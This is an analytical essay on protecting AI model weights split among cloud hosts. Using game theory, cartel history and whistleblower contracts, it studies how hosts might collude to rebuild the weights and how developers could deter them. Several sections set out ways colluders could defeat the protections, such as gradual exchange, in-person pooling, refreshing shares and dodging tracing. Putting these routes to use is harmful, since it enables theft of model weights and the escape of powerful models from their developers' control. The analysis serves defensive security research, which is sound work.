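Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol has a serious flaw when the secret is a model's weights, because its design relies on no party having outside information about the secret. A host can easily recognise a real model by running it and comparing its answers with those of the developer's public service. The host that replies last in each round could test what it has received and stop replying as soon as the model works. This weakness is unavoidable without simultaneous messages, but hosts could prevent one another from exploiting it by setting a reply deadline shorter than the time a test takes.

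### What colluders must know about each other

A safe choice of α or β depends on how much each host values having the only copy of the model, and a host that plans to cheat will understate this. Asharov and Lindell (2009) prove in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* that, with two parties, no single protocol works for every possible value of a sole copy, even with simultaneous messages.

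The proof considers a party that stops just before sending its next message and so has one more message than its partner. If a sole copy is valuable enough, even a small informational lead makes this worthwhile, so each round may reveal only a little. Write U⁺ for the payoff from learning the secret alone, U for the payoff when both learn it, and U⁻⁻ for the payoff when only the other party does. Asharov and Lindell define a threshold

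β = (U − U⁻⁻)/(U⁺ − U⁻⁻)

and show that one message can put a party's chance of knowing the secret at most 2β above its partner's. The expected number of rounds must then exceed 1/(8√β). As U⁺ grows, β shrinks and the minimum number of rounds rises without limit, so any fixed protocol fails for some payoffs.

This is a weak barrier in practice. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, the bound is about 0.2 rounds, which is too low to rule out any protocol. Even if a sole copy were worth 10,000 times as much as a shared one, the bound would be only 12.5 rounds. Colluders also need only an upper limit on each other's payoffs, not the exact values. If two hosts are sure that neither values a sole copy at more than 100 times a shared one, they can use Gordon and Katz's protocol with β just under 1% and expect to finish in a little over 100 attempts. With three or more parties, the barrier largely disappears.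 The journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011), gives a single mechanism that works for essentially all payoffs in a constant expected number of rounds.

Asharov and Lindell also worry that a party may gain more from giving its partner a false secret than from learning the true one. Without simultaneous messages, a protocol can prevent this only if its designer knows how much the party would gain from the deception. Hosts that compete in AI might well want a rival to build its products on a damaged model.

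### The developer wants the opposite

All these researchers want the parties to rebuild the secret, whereas a developer that splits its weights wants the hosts never to do so. The impossibility theorems therefore describe obstacles to collusion, and the protocols show how hosts could overcome them. Desmedt and Slinko come closest to the developer's view. They point out that in some uses of secret sharing, including joint computation, the parties should use their shares without recovering the secret, and that incentives against recovery would make these systems more attractive.

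Such incentives disappear when the secret is not rivalrous. The standard results assume that a secret is worth less to each holder when more people know it, whereas Desmedt and Slinko analyse one whose recovery benefits everyone and where taking part costs each member c. Any coalition just large enough to recover the secret can do so in equilibrium if each member's benefit exceeds c. Hosts that want a model for internal research and hardly compete with each other are close to this case. If a sole copy were worth only $1.2 billion to a host, compared with $1 billion for a shared one, β could be as high as 0.83, and the exchange would usually succeed at the first or second attempt.

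The exchange problem also changes when the hosts sell to an outsider. Lin and colleagues distinguish their blockchain committee from rational secret sharing because the committee's members sell access to a buyer instead of recovering the secret among themselves. Hosts could likewise send their shares directly to a buyer, so that no host holds another's share. They would then have to trust the buyer to pay, and the buyer would have to trust that the shares were real.

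### How much protection distrust gives

Distrust could stop hosts from colluding if they deal with each other only once and at a distance, and if the weights are worth far more to a sole owner than to several. Three large companies that already do business together have several ways to overcome this distrust, even without an enforceable agreement.

Penalties don't make the colluding hosts distrust each other more if they are as heavy for a failed attempt as for a successful theft. Subtracting the same expected penalty from the payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 leaves the limits on α and β unchanged. The penalty affects only whether the hosts attempt the theft at all.

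One way around the problem is to exchange the weights gradually. If hosts divide the model into 1,000 batches and swap one at a time, a host that stops early is never more than one batch ahead. In theory this fails, because everyone knows which batch is the last. Halpern and Teague extend their impossibility theorem to information that parties can learn in pieces. But the theorem applies even when the gain from withholding is tiny. Before the last batch, every host already has 99.9% of the weights and could probably repair the rest with some training of its own. A host that withheld that batch would gain very little and would lose its partners for any later theft. Stopping halfway is no better, since half a model is nearly useless.

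Hosts also need to know that the shares they receive are genuine, because a host could send random numbers and keep its real share. A crude test is to check whether the reconstructed weights are plausible. In PUMA's format, if all weights lie between −8 and 8, they take up 2²² of the 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a random false number has about one chance in four trillion of producing a plausible weight. A saboteur could instead add small errors that pass this test and show up only when somebody runs the finished model. PUMA's arrangement offers some protection against these errors too, because two hosts hold each number and a recipient can compare their copies if all three hosts collude. If the developer signs its shares to catch hosts that corrupt the computation, colluders can use the same signatures to confirm that the shares they receive are genuine.

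Joint computation by itself doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the model at the same time. Halpern and Teague note that the standard protocols have a known maximum length, so a host can withhold its message at the final step, when the parties open the result. To prevent this, colluders would have to add fake rounds or find a device they all trust. Trusted hardware on a machine that none of them controls could collect the shares, test the model and release copies only after every share had arrived.

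A meeting would be simpler still. Gordon and Katz avoid protocols that use sealed envelopes and ballot boxes because such tools seem hard to provide unless the parties are in the same place. Three companies can easily send staff to the same place. One share of a model with 70 billion weights, at 8 bytes each, takes up 560 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The staff could combine the shares from three drives on one computer, test the result and make three copies while everyone watched, although this would create witnesses.

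Colluders can also benefit from having a few honest members, meaning hosts that keep their promises to the other colluders. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) shows that when there is a small honest minority among many self-interested parties, a two-round protocol lets everyone learn the secret with high probability. The result applies better to large committees than to a group of three hosts.

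Hosts could also avoid the exchange by using the model without rebuilding it. They would run the joint computation on their own prompts, outside the service they sell, and share the answers. No host would have a full copy to take, and any host could end the arrangement by stopping its machines. This is hardly worth doing today, at the projected 27 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, but it will become more useful to colluders as developers make the computation faster.

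## How a coalition of hosts forms and divides the gains

Before hosts can exchange shares, one of them has to suggest the theft, and enough of them have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. Cooperative game theory analyzes such divisions in terms of what each possible group could earn on its own. This is a simple game, because a group of hosts either holds the t shares needed to rebuild the model or doesn't. A group that does is called a winning coalition. Lin and colleagues describe their blockchain committees in the same terms, but they treat each coalition as a single player and don't ask how its members came to agree.

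Suppose any winning coalition gains $3 billion in total, other groups gain nothing, and hosts can pay each other in cash. Penalties are considered later.

### The core and the Shapley value

A division of the $3 billion is in the core if no group of hosts could earn more on its own than the division gives its members. When all three shares are needed, only the full group earns anything, so every division that gives no host a negative amount is in the core, even one that gives host A $2.9 billion, B $0.1 billion and C nothing.

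When any two shares are enough, each pair could take the whole prize. If the hosts receive x_A, x_B and x_C, a stable division has to satisfy

x_A + x_B ≥ 3, x_A + x_C ≥ 3, x_B + x_C ≥ 3.

Adding the three conditions counts each host twice, so the hosts' shares would have to total at least $4.5 billion. Only $3 billion is available, so the core is empty. If the hosts agree on $1 billion each, A and B can drop C and take $1.5 billion each. C can then offer A $2 billion, B can make C a better offer, and so on. The deposits needed to deter every pair also came to $4.5 billion, because they have to satisfy the same three conditions.

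The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a single division instead of a range. It treats the hosts as joining the coalition one at a time and credits each with the amount it adds to the coalition's earnings. A host's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders. If all three shares are needed, the last host to arrive adds the $3 billion. Each host is last in two of the six orders, so its value is $1 billion. If two shares are needed, the second host to arrive gets the credit, and each host's value is again $1 billion.

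The hosts may also differ in what they can do with the model.

| Game | Core (A, B, C), $ billion | Shapley value (A, B, C), $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| All three shares needed | Every non-negative division of 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Any two enough | Empty | 1, 1, 1 |
| Any two enough, but only A can use the model | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Any two enough; B and C gain only 1 without A | Empty | 1.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

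In the third game, B and C want cash for their shares, and A needs only one of them. Each would undercut the other rather than be left out, so in the core A keeps everything. The Shapley value is still positive for B and C because it averages each host's contribution over all the orders in which the hosts could join, including those in which B or C completes the coalition. It doesn't predict which agreement will last.

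### Vetoes and spare hosts

A host whose share is indispensable can hold out for more money. Suppose each host would lose only its hosting contract if the collusion were discovered. The expected penalty is then $0.54 billion, so no host joins for less than that. If A and B have already committed, C can demand up to 3 − 2 × 0.54 = $1.92 billion and leave them barely better off than if they had stayed honest. Each host therefore wants to sign last, which can delay or prevent the deal.

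An indispensable host with a lot to lose can block the theft. If its expected penalty exceeds $1.92 billion, the other two can't afford to pay it enough to join. At p = 0.3, that corresponds to a loss of more than $6.4 billion. The low estimate of the loss for a company worth $3.8 trillion was $19 billion, which gives an expected penalty of $5.7 billion, more than the whole prize. But if any two shares are enough, the other hosts can leave this company out. In general, a developer needs n − t + 1 such hosts, so that the rest hold fewer than t shares. This protection disappears if p is close to zero.

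Spare hosts also make shares cheaper. If only A can use the model and it needs a share from either B or C, competition between B and C pushes the price of a share down towards $0.54 billion. If A needs both shares, B and C can each hold out for a higher price.

The deal also depends on the hosts being able to pay each other. A host that can't use the model has no reason to join unless the others pay it, and they would have to explain a payment of half a billion dollars in their accounts. Cloud companies that already buy services from each other could hide the payment in the prices of those services.

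### When hosts can plan together

When all three shares are needed, keeping them private would remain a Nash equilibrium even if the stolen model were worth $100 billion to each host. A proof that no single host gains by deviating is therefore very weak evidence about whether a group will collude.

Robert Aumann defined a stricter standard in 1959 called strong equilibrium, in which no group can benefit every member by changing its choices together. In the running example, three hosts that pool their shares each gain an average of 1 − 0.54 = $0.46 billion, so honest hosting is not a strong equilibrium.

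Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this standard too strong, because it rejects an agreement even when the deviating group wouldn't stick to its own deviation. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker standard for players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations, meaning those from which no smaller group of the deviators would want to deviate again.

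The strong and coalition-proof standards give different results when hosts would exchange all their shares simultaneously. All three hosts would gain by sending their shares, so honest hosting isn't a strong equilibrium. But each host would then prefer to withhold its own share and keep the only copy of the weights, so the plan to pool isn't self-enforcing and honest hosting is coalition-proof.

This protection lasts only while the colluders distrust each other. If they combine the shares in person, nobody can gain by withholding a share, and honest hosting is no longer coalition-proof either. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* observes that players in real life can almost always communicate somehow, so a developer can't rely on keeping the hosts apart. Incentive-compatible non-collusion should therefore meet Aumann's standard.

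*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992) applies the weaker standard to bargaining. One player proposes a coalition and a division, and the other members accept or reject it in turn. Whoever rejects it may make the next proposal. If the core is empty, only two of the players form a coalition. When any two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, the two hosts in the coalition get $1.5 billion each and the third gets nothing.

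The excluded host, C, might try to break up the pair by promising to accept only $1.4 billion from A. But once A made that offer, C would do better to reject it and offer B $1.5 billion, so A has no reason to believe the promise. In the last game in the table, the same reasoning gives A $2.5 billion and its partner $0.5 billion. Moldovanu's results cover only strategies that ignore the history of the bargaining, and no strong equilibrium exists when the core is empty.

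An empty core may therefore do little to protect the developer. Which pair will form becomes harder to predict, but any pair can steal the model, and their agreement has to hold only until they have copied the shares. The excluded host can also pool shares with either of the others later and make another copy, which would lower the value of the earlier copies. Lin and colleagues leave the race between overlapping coalitions as an open problem.

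### The risk of making the first approach

A host that proposes a theft gives the other hosts something to report, but all these models assume that hosts can discuss a theft without risk.

Suppose the host it approaches accepts with probability q, reports the proposal with probability r, and otherwise declines and stays silent. Let G be the proposer's average gain if the collusion goes ahead, and F its loss if the other host reports it. With one partner to recruit, proposing pays if

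qG > rF.

In the running example, G is $0.46 billion. If a reported proposer loses its hosting contract, F is $1.8 billion, and acceptance has to be at least 3.9 times as likely as a report.

If the proposer needs two partners and approaches them in turn, both have to accept, and either can report. The condition becomes q²G > (r + qr)F. With k partners, it is

r < (G/F) × q^k(1 − q)/(1 − q^k).

The table shows the highest reporting risk at which a proposal still pays, keeping the gain per host fixed.

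| Hosts needed, including the proposer | Highest r if q = 0.5 | Highest r if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8% | Any (at most 20% is possible) |
| 3 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.85% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.025% | 0.79% |

Raising the threshold therefore adds another company to persuade and makes the first approach riskier. At q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a host that needs both of the others loses $155 million on average by proposing. If it needs only one, it gains an average of $50 million by approaching a single host, or $70 million if it can turn to the other after a silent refusal.

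A host that has only received a proposal to collude can report it without incriminating itself. Deng and colleagues argue that a rival will use evidence of a leak against whoever supplied it. Their argument is therefore more convincing at this stage than after two hosts have swapped shares. In 1982, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned Howard Putnam, the head of Braniff, and suggested that both airlines raise their fares by 20%. Putnam recorded the call and gave the tape to the US Justice Department. Since the two had reached no agreement, the government couldn't charge a conspiracy and sued for attempted monopolisation instead.

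If a host suggests pooling shares and nobody accepts, the suggestion may likewise not be a crime, but the developer could still end the contract. Rewards for reporting would increase r, particularly if they also cover plans. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes rewards for exposing collusion in systems of cooperating robots, and its scheme lets participants report an agreement before anyone has carried it out.

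Proposers can reduce the danger by hinting or by using an intermediary. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) analyses public letters and collective whistleblowing, in which the first person to sign is exposed if nobody follows. Its solution is an administrator who keeps the names secret until enough people have signed, then publishes them. Hosts that wanted to collude could do the same by each privately telling an intermediary whether it was willing. The intermediary would reveal the answers only if all three said yes.

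A host that wanted to expose the others could still pretend to be willing. If potential informers always do this, the go-between fails to screen them out but still protects the proposer when one of the other two hosts declines. At q = 0.5, this protection raises the highest reporting risk at which the proposal is worth making from 4.3% to about 6%. However, the go-between could also inform on the hosts.

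*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a study of mechanisms that reward colluders for exposing each other, starts with a coalition that already exists. It leaves the "collusion formation phase", in which players propose, join and leave coalitions, to future work. Later research seems to have filled only parts of this gap. Lin and colleagues calculate what would deter each coalition but not how it would form, and the work on conditional disclosure doesn't deal with secret shares. Moldovanu's older model includes offers and refusals but no way to report an offer. No published model appears to combine bargaining over shares with the risk that a proposal reaches the developer.

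### Bargaining when hosts hide what they would accept

A proposer also has to guess what a partner would accept. Only the partner knows how much it fears discovery or what it could do with the model, and it has a reason to overstate the least it would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this kind of private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible minimum prices, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can complete every worthwhile trade.

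Suppose A wants to buy B's share. A's value for it and B's minimum price are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. Even under the best possible procedure, they trade only if A's value exceeds B's minimum by at least $250 million. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

A very large prize removes much of this obstacle. If A would gain $3 billion and knows that B's minimum is below $1 billion, A can offer $1 billion and B will accept. Hidden information protects the weights better when the gain only slightly exceeds the hosts' expected penalties, or when many hosts can each veto the deal. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990) showed that when everyone in a large group must consent to a costly joint project, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project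 is worthwhile.

### How many companies can collude

Price-fixing cartels provide evidence on how large a group of companies can get and still collude. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. The average cartel had 7.4 members, and the largest had 35. Half lasted at least seven years. Only six broke up mainly because members cheated, while almost four-fifths ended after the authorities intervened.

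Large cartels usually had help from a third party. In data that Connor (2011) presented, cartels with such help averaged 15.5 companies, and those with no known helper averaged 4.7. Levenstein and Suslow also note that many large cartels relied on a trade association. Three hosts are few enough to organise a theft without such help.

It is less clear that small cartels last longer. Richard Posner (1970) found that 52% of American cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. With only 28 large cartels in the sample, the difference could easily be chance. George Symeonidis (2003) studied 151 British industries where cartels were legal and registered, so the sample didn't depend on who got caught. Collusion was more common in more concentrated industries, but only up to a point. Companies in the most concentrated industries may be too unequal to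 agree, or they may keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Hosts would need an explicit agreement, because they can't pool shares without communicating.

Price-fixing also differs from weight theft because a firm outside the cartel can weaken it by producing more. Monsanto refused to join a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, and its growing output left the cartel with little effect on prices. A host that refuses to pool its share can stop the theft only if the others need that share. Price-fixers also have to keep cooperating for years, whereas hosts need to cooperate only briefly to steal a single model. Evidence on how long cartels last is therefore most relevant to hosts that plan to steal each new model.

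Cartels also had trouble dividing their gains. About a third of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample compensated members whose sales differed from their allotted share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Failed negotiations could lead a member to report the others. In February 2005, the members of a wax cartel met in Hamburg and couldn't agree on prices. The following month, Shell reported the cartel to the European Commission in exchange for leniency.

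## Contracts that pay a colluder to betray the others

Shell escaped a fine by being the first to report the wax cartel. A developer can write a similar offer into its hosting contracts, so any host planning a theft has to worry that a partner will join and then report it.

### Three contracts for two clouds

Dong, Wang and colleagues (*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, 2017) designed contracts that pay a colluder to betray the other, for a client that hires two cloud companies to compute the same task. The client compares the two answers and accepts them if they match. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of correctness, which typically requires between a thousand and a billion times as much work as the task itself. But the clouds can agree on a wrong answer, skip the work and keep the client's money.

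The three contracts are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out under fixed rules. The table lists the amounts involved, with invented figures.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | The client's payment to each cloud | $10 |
| c | A cloud's cost of doing the task | $6 |
| d | The deposit each cloud leaves with the client | $40 |
| h | The fee of a trusted referee who can redo the task | $25 |
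| b | The bribe a ringleader pays the other cloud | $2 |
| u | The deposit each cloud puts into the colluders' own agreement | $60 |

Under the *Prisoner's Contract*, the client pays both clouds and returns their deposits if their answers match. If the answers differ, the referee redoes the task, and any cloud that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit. When only one cloud cheated, the honest one also receives the cheater's deposit, minus the referee's fee. Each cloud chooses its answer without seeing the other's, and faces these payoffs:

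| This cloud sends | The other sends the correct answer | The other sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | w − c = $4 | w − c + d − h = $19 |
| The agreed wrong answer | −d = −$40 | w = $10 |

A cloud earns more by giving the correct answer in both columns, so both clouds do the work and earn $4 each, although they could have earned $10 each by colluding. The deposit must satisfy d > c + h, or a cloud would gain nothing by betraying a partner that cheats. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work is then the only sequential equilibrium, a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for players who can't see all of each other's moves.

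The clouds can escape this dilemma with a *Colluder's Contract*. One cloud, the ringleader, offers the other a bribe b, and both put down a deposit u. If both send the agreed wrong answer, they get their deposits back and the ringleader's partner keeps the bribe. If only one does, it takes all the money in the contract. The ringleader gains as long as b < c, since it pays the bribe instead of doing the work. The deposit u must exceed z + d − b, which is $57 here, where z is the $19 that a lone honest cloud earns. A cloud that secretly sent the correct answer would then gain $19 from the client but lose $60 to its partner, so both cheat.

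The client responds with a *Traitor's Contract*, which it offers to the first cloud that reports a collusion. The reporter still sends the agreed wrong answer under the original contract, so its partner can't take its deposit, and separately sends the client the correct answer. The client calls the referee, who finds that both clouds cheated, and each loses its deposit d. The client then pays the reporter w + 2d − h, or $65, which covers the lost deposit and adds a reward. A cloud that makes a false report forfeits an amount equal to the referee's fee.

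To report safely, a cloud must wait until its partner has signed the Colluder's Contract, then sign with the client before signing the Colluder's Contract itself. The ringleader signs the Colluder's Contract first, so only the other cloud can report safely.

| What happens | Ringleader | Other cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a collusion | $4 | $4 |
| Both collude and nobody reports | $8 | $12 |
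| Both collude and the other cloud reports | −$42 | $21 |

The ringleader first decides whether to propose a collusion. The other cloud then decides whether to join and whether to report it. Once the ringleader has signed, the other cloud earns most by joining and reporting. The ringleader foresees a loss of $42 and makes no proposal, so both clouds do the work.

Dong and colleagues' contract depends on a referee who can prove that an answer is wrong by redoing the task. Hosts that pool their shares still return correct answers, so redoing the task would not expose them. A contract against pooling needs a different kind of proof. *ETHTID* (2021), which describes a system for disclosing secrets on the Ethereum blockchain, considers a similar contract and concludes that it would work only if the program could efficiently check whatever information the colluders exchange. The paper also warns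 that a reward might tempt members to work together to recover another member's secret and then frame that member.

### A race to report

Hosts that pool their shares gain information they shouldn't have, and a contract can reward one of them for proving that it has this information. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) proposes an early version of such a contract. Any member of a colluding group can claim a reward, and the contract fines every other participant because the evidence doesn't reveal who colluded.

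*More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) works out the payments for private information retrieval, a technique that lets a user fetch an entry from a database held by several servers without revealing which entry. Each server receives a query that reveals nothing alone, but all the queries together identify the entry. The user therefore depends on the servers not to collude, just as a developer depends on hosts that hold shares of model weights.

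A guessing game illustrates the idea. A game master splits a secret bit, 0 or 1, among several players, who can recover it only by combining all their shares. The first to announce the bit correctly wins $2, and each of the others loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4. Guessing blindly loses $1 on average (half of 2 − 4). If three players combine their shares, they all race to announce the bit, and a player with a one-in-three chance of winning loses $2 on average. Any player that isn't faster than the others therefore prefers not to combine shares.

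In the full mechanism, the user pays each server a fee λ_s. The first server to prove that it knows the secret receives a reward λ_r, while each accomplice pays a fine λ_p and loses its fee. With t servers, all of them needed, and a secret worth V to each, collusion doesn't pay in a single round if

λ_s + λ_p × (t − 1)/t > V.

The fraction is a colluder's chance of losing the race. For three hosts with a V of $1 billion, and ignoring the fee, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion. The one-shot condition required a loss of $3.33 billion because the theft was discovered only 30% of the time. Here one of the colluders always reports the theft, so p no longer matters.

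Gong and colleagues set the reward for reporting at zero in the single-round case. A host that expects its partners to stay silent then gains nothing by reporting, so all the hosts staying silent can also be an equilibrium. Even a small reward eliminates that equilibrium.

When the servers meet repeatedly, they can agree never to report and to shun anyone who does. The mechanism counters this by choosing a few servers at random from a large pool, so that the same ones rarely meet again. The reward must also exceed

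δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − q) × V,

where q is a lower bound on the chance that a server's next partners are all strangers. With 10,000 servers, two per query, a δ of 0.99 and secrets worth $100, a reward of $0.99 is enough.

Hosting has no such pool. If the same three hosts receive every new model, q is zero. Suppose there is one new model a year, each worth $1 billion to each host, and δ is 0.9. The reward λ_r then has to exceed $9 billion, the value of the later thefts that a host loses its part in by betraying the others. To stop a user from inventing a collusion with one server's help, the mechanism also requires the payment to each host, λ_s, to exceed λ_r/(t − 1). With t = 3, that would mean paying each host more than $4.5 billion per model.

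A server can also sell its information after it leaves. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest holding its deposit for a set period after its last query. For model weights, this period would have to last until the model is obsolete.

Rewards have no effect inside a group whose members trust each other completely and never report one another. Gong (2025) concludes in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* that payments can only limit the size of such a group, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. Weights that hosts use for internal research may lose little value as more hosts learn them.

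### Identifying the colluders

Suppose any two of hosts A, B and C can rebuild a model. A and B pool their shares, and A reports first. The contract fines both B and C, even though C did nothing, because A's proof shows only that somebody colluded. This problem doesn't arise if rebuilding the model takes all three shares, because then every host must have taken part.

The danger to C is greatest if B is malicious, meaning B may act against its own interests. A can then safely join B, report the theft and collect the reward, because B won't race A to report. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simple race deters theft only if every group able to recover the secret contains at least two self-interested members. With a threshold of t, the race can therefore tolerate up to t − 2 malicious parties, or none when two shares are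 enough to recover the secret. With t − 1 malicious parties, all n − t parties outside the colluding group can lose money.

They propose changing which groups can recover the secret. In an ordinary three-of-seven scheme, any of 35 groups of three can do so. Their example allows only these seven:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Every pair of parties appears in exactly one group of three, an arrangement known as a Steiner system. If parties 1 and 4 report a collusion and their group is {1, 4, 5}, the third colluder must be 5. The contract rewards 1 and 4, fines 5, and neither rewards nor fines the others. Gong and colleagues call this arrangement trackable.

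This rule still fails if two groups collude at about the same time. Suppose {1,4,5} and {3,5,6} both recover the secret, and parties 1 and 3 report first. The only group containing both is {1,2,3}, so the contract would fine party 2, which is innocent. The final rule therefore uses the third member's identity only when exactly two parties report. If more report, it fines a late reporter, usually the last, and rewards the others. Colluders in a slower group then don't report, because they would risk being last and paying the fine.

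With seven parties, the rule never penalises honest parties if at most two of the seven are malicious, but it deters collusion only if none are. If one member of a group is malicious, the other two, if self-interested, can both collude, report and collect rewards. A larger Steiner system, with 13 parties in groups of four, still deters collusion when one party is malicious and protects honest parties when up to three are.

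Trackability also makes a system easier to interrupt. If parties 1, 2 and 3 go offline, none of the seven groups is complete, whereas an ordinary three-of-seven scheme keeps working until five parties fail. A developer would probably also struggle to find seven suitable hosts. An ordinary threshold scheme can't provide the same protection, since Gong and colleagues prove that no mechanism in their model can both deter collusion in such a scheme and fully protect innocent parties.

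### Paying a sole whistleblower

Kelkar and colleagues analyse a mechanism in which the order of the reports doesn't matter. In its basic form, each of n hosts deposits V + ε/(n − 1), where ε is a small amount. If nobody reports a theft, all the hosts get their deposits back. If anyone does, every host loses its deposit, including the reporter. A sole reporter receives V + ε, but if there are two or more reports, the contract pays nobody. Hosts report anonymously and without knowing whether others have reported.

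For the running example, let ε be $2 million. Each host deposits $1.001 billion, and a sole reporter receives $1.002 billion.

| After all three hosts have pooled their shares | Reporter's total gain | Each other host's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | – | $1 billion |
| One host reports | $1.001 billion | −$1 million |
| Two or more report | −$1 million | −$1 million |

The hosts don't collude because they expect that one of them would report the theft. After a theft, a host that can prove it gains $1 million by reporting it if nobody else does. If somebody else reports, the host loses its deposit whether it reports or not. Reporting is therefore never worse than silence and sometimes better, so universal silence can't be an equilibrium. But once anyone reports, at least two of the three hosts end up worse off than if they had stayed honest. A host that expects to be one of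 them refuses to pool its share, and the theft fails without that share. The argument requires only one host to be able to prove the theft.

The main cost is the money tied up in deposits. At the example's interest rate of 11.1%, a $1.001 billion deposit costs a host about $111 million a year, more than half its hosting profit, though less if the deposit earns interest. The developer would probably have to cover this cost through higher fees. The deposit's cost doesn't depend on p, but paying hosts enough for the threat of dismissal alone to deter them would cost an extra $170 million a year per host at a p of 0.3, and $3.5 billion at 0.03.

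The deposit has to stay in place after the contract ends, but it can shrink as the weights lose value. In the running example, it can fall to about $62.5 million after two years.

The developer also has to estimate V correctly. If the weights turn out to be worth $1.5 billion to each host, all three can steal them, forfeit their deposits and still gain about $500 million each.

Kelkar and colleagues assume that the hosts keep the benefit of the theft after someone reports it. If a court could instead stop all of them from using the weights before they gained anything, a reporter would give up $1 billion by reporting, and its reward would have to make up for that. If the reporter received all three deposits, it would get its own back and gain the other two, so each deposit would have to exceed only $0.5 billion. But nobody can prove that a host has deleted its copy, so a developer can't rely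 on deposits this small being enough.

If two of the three shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, the same payments deter any pair of hosts, but the third host loses its deposit if anyone reports, even if it is innocent. Colluders can also require deposits from each other and confiscate them if anyone reports. Countering this requires a stronger version of the mechanism.

### What a host could prove

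Gong points out that Kelkar and colleagues mostly leave open how a colluder would obtain its proof. For model weights, obtaining the proof may be the hardest part.

A host could try to report a colluder by proving that it knows the colluder's share. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) call a scheme built on such proofs secret sharing with snitching. Colluders might try to avoid being reported by recovering the secret through a joint computation that keeps each share hidden. The scheme makes this impractical because recovery requires a very large number of hashes (short fingerprints of data), which one machine can calculate quickly but a joint computation can't. According to an IACR (2025) notice of follow-up work, the protection holds as long as there is no large group of parties who trust one another.

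A scheme that makes joint computation impractical would also stop the service that hosts are paid to provide.

Colluding hosts can also refresh their shares just before exchanging them. They still recover the weights, but no host learns another's original share.

Traceable secret sharing is designed to identify people who sell their shares to outsiders. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises for shares and promises the sellers immunity. In later work, such as *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025), a group with too few shares to recover the secret sells a program that reveals the secret once the buyer adds the missing shares. An investigator who obtains the program can test it and identify at least one seller. In the original scheme, share size grows with the square of the secret's size.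 *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) reduces this to proportional growth, provided that the program outputs the whole secret. Tracing could help catch a host that offers its share on a black market, but hosts that pool enough shares for their own use produce no program to trace.

Colluders find it harder to avoid creating proof that a host knows the weights themselves, because they want a copy of the weights. A judge could ask the reporter for the values at 20 randomly chosen positions in the model and compare them with the developer's copy. If a guesser had at most a 10% chance of getting each value right, its chance of getting all 20 right would be at most one in 10²⁰. The reporter could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the values without revealing them.

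Answers from the model wouldn't be enough to prove collusion. Kelkar and colleagues show that someone who secretly receives answers from colluding servers can prove the collusion if anyone can verify the answers, as with digital signatures. But a language model's answer carries no proof of where it came from, and the person reporting it could have got it from the public service. If the hosts ran the model through a secret joint computation without rebuilding it, none of them would have the weights as evidence.

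A contract that relies on a court or an arbitrator instead of a program could also accept ordinary evidence, such as messages, payment records or a recording of a meeting. A host's employees could supply this evidence too. It would show who took part, which knowledge of the weights alone can't do.

### False alarms

Knowing the weights doesn't prove that the hosts colluded. An intruder might have stolen them from the developer, or the developer's staff might have leaked them. A host that obtained a copy could then report collusion that never took place.

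The one-whistle mechanism would encourage any host that found leaked weights to report. In the running example, a sole reporter gains $1 million and loses nothing extra if somebody else reports too. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance each year of leaking from elsewhere, and every leak leads to a report. An honest host could then expect to lose about $20 million a year, a tenth of its hosting profit.

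A host might also use the mechanism to hurt its competitors. Since a sole reporter receives slightly more than it forfeits, it could make two rivals lose a billion dollars each at no cost to itself. The developer has the weights and could supply them to a friendly host, so it should never receive the forfeited deposits, which would give it another reason to do so.

Gong and colleagues use fines and decoys to discourage false reports in verifiable secret sharing. The fine for a wrong report makes guessing unprofitable. The dealer also shares random strings as decoys and shuffles the shares, so that a party who already knows something about the secret can't tell which of its shares to base a false report on.

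A developer could adapt this by hiding random numbers among the weights and multiplying them by a secret-shared zero, so they never affect the model's answers. Hosts that rebuilt everything would recover these numbers, but an intruder who copied the developer's ordinary version of the model wouldn't. A valid report of collusion would have to include some of the numbers. The hosts would still have to trust the developer to keep the numbers secret or delete them, and an intruder who broke into all three hosts could also recover them.

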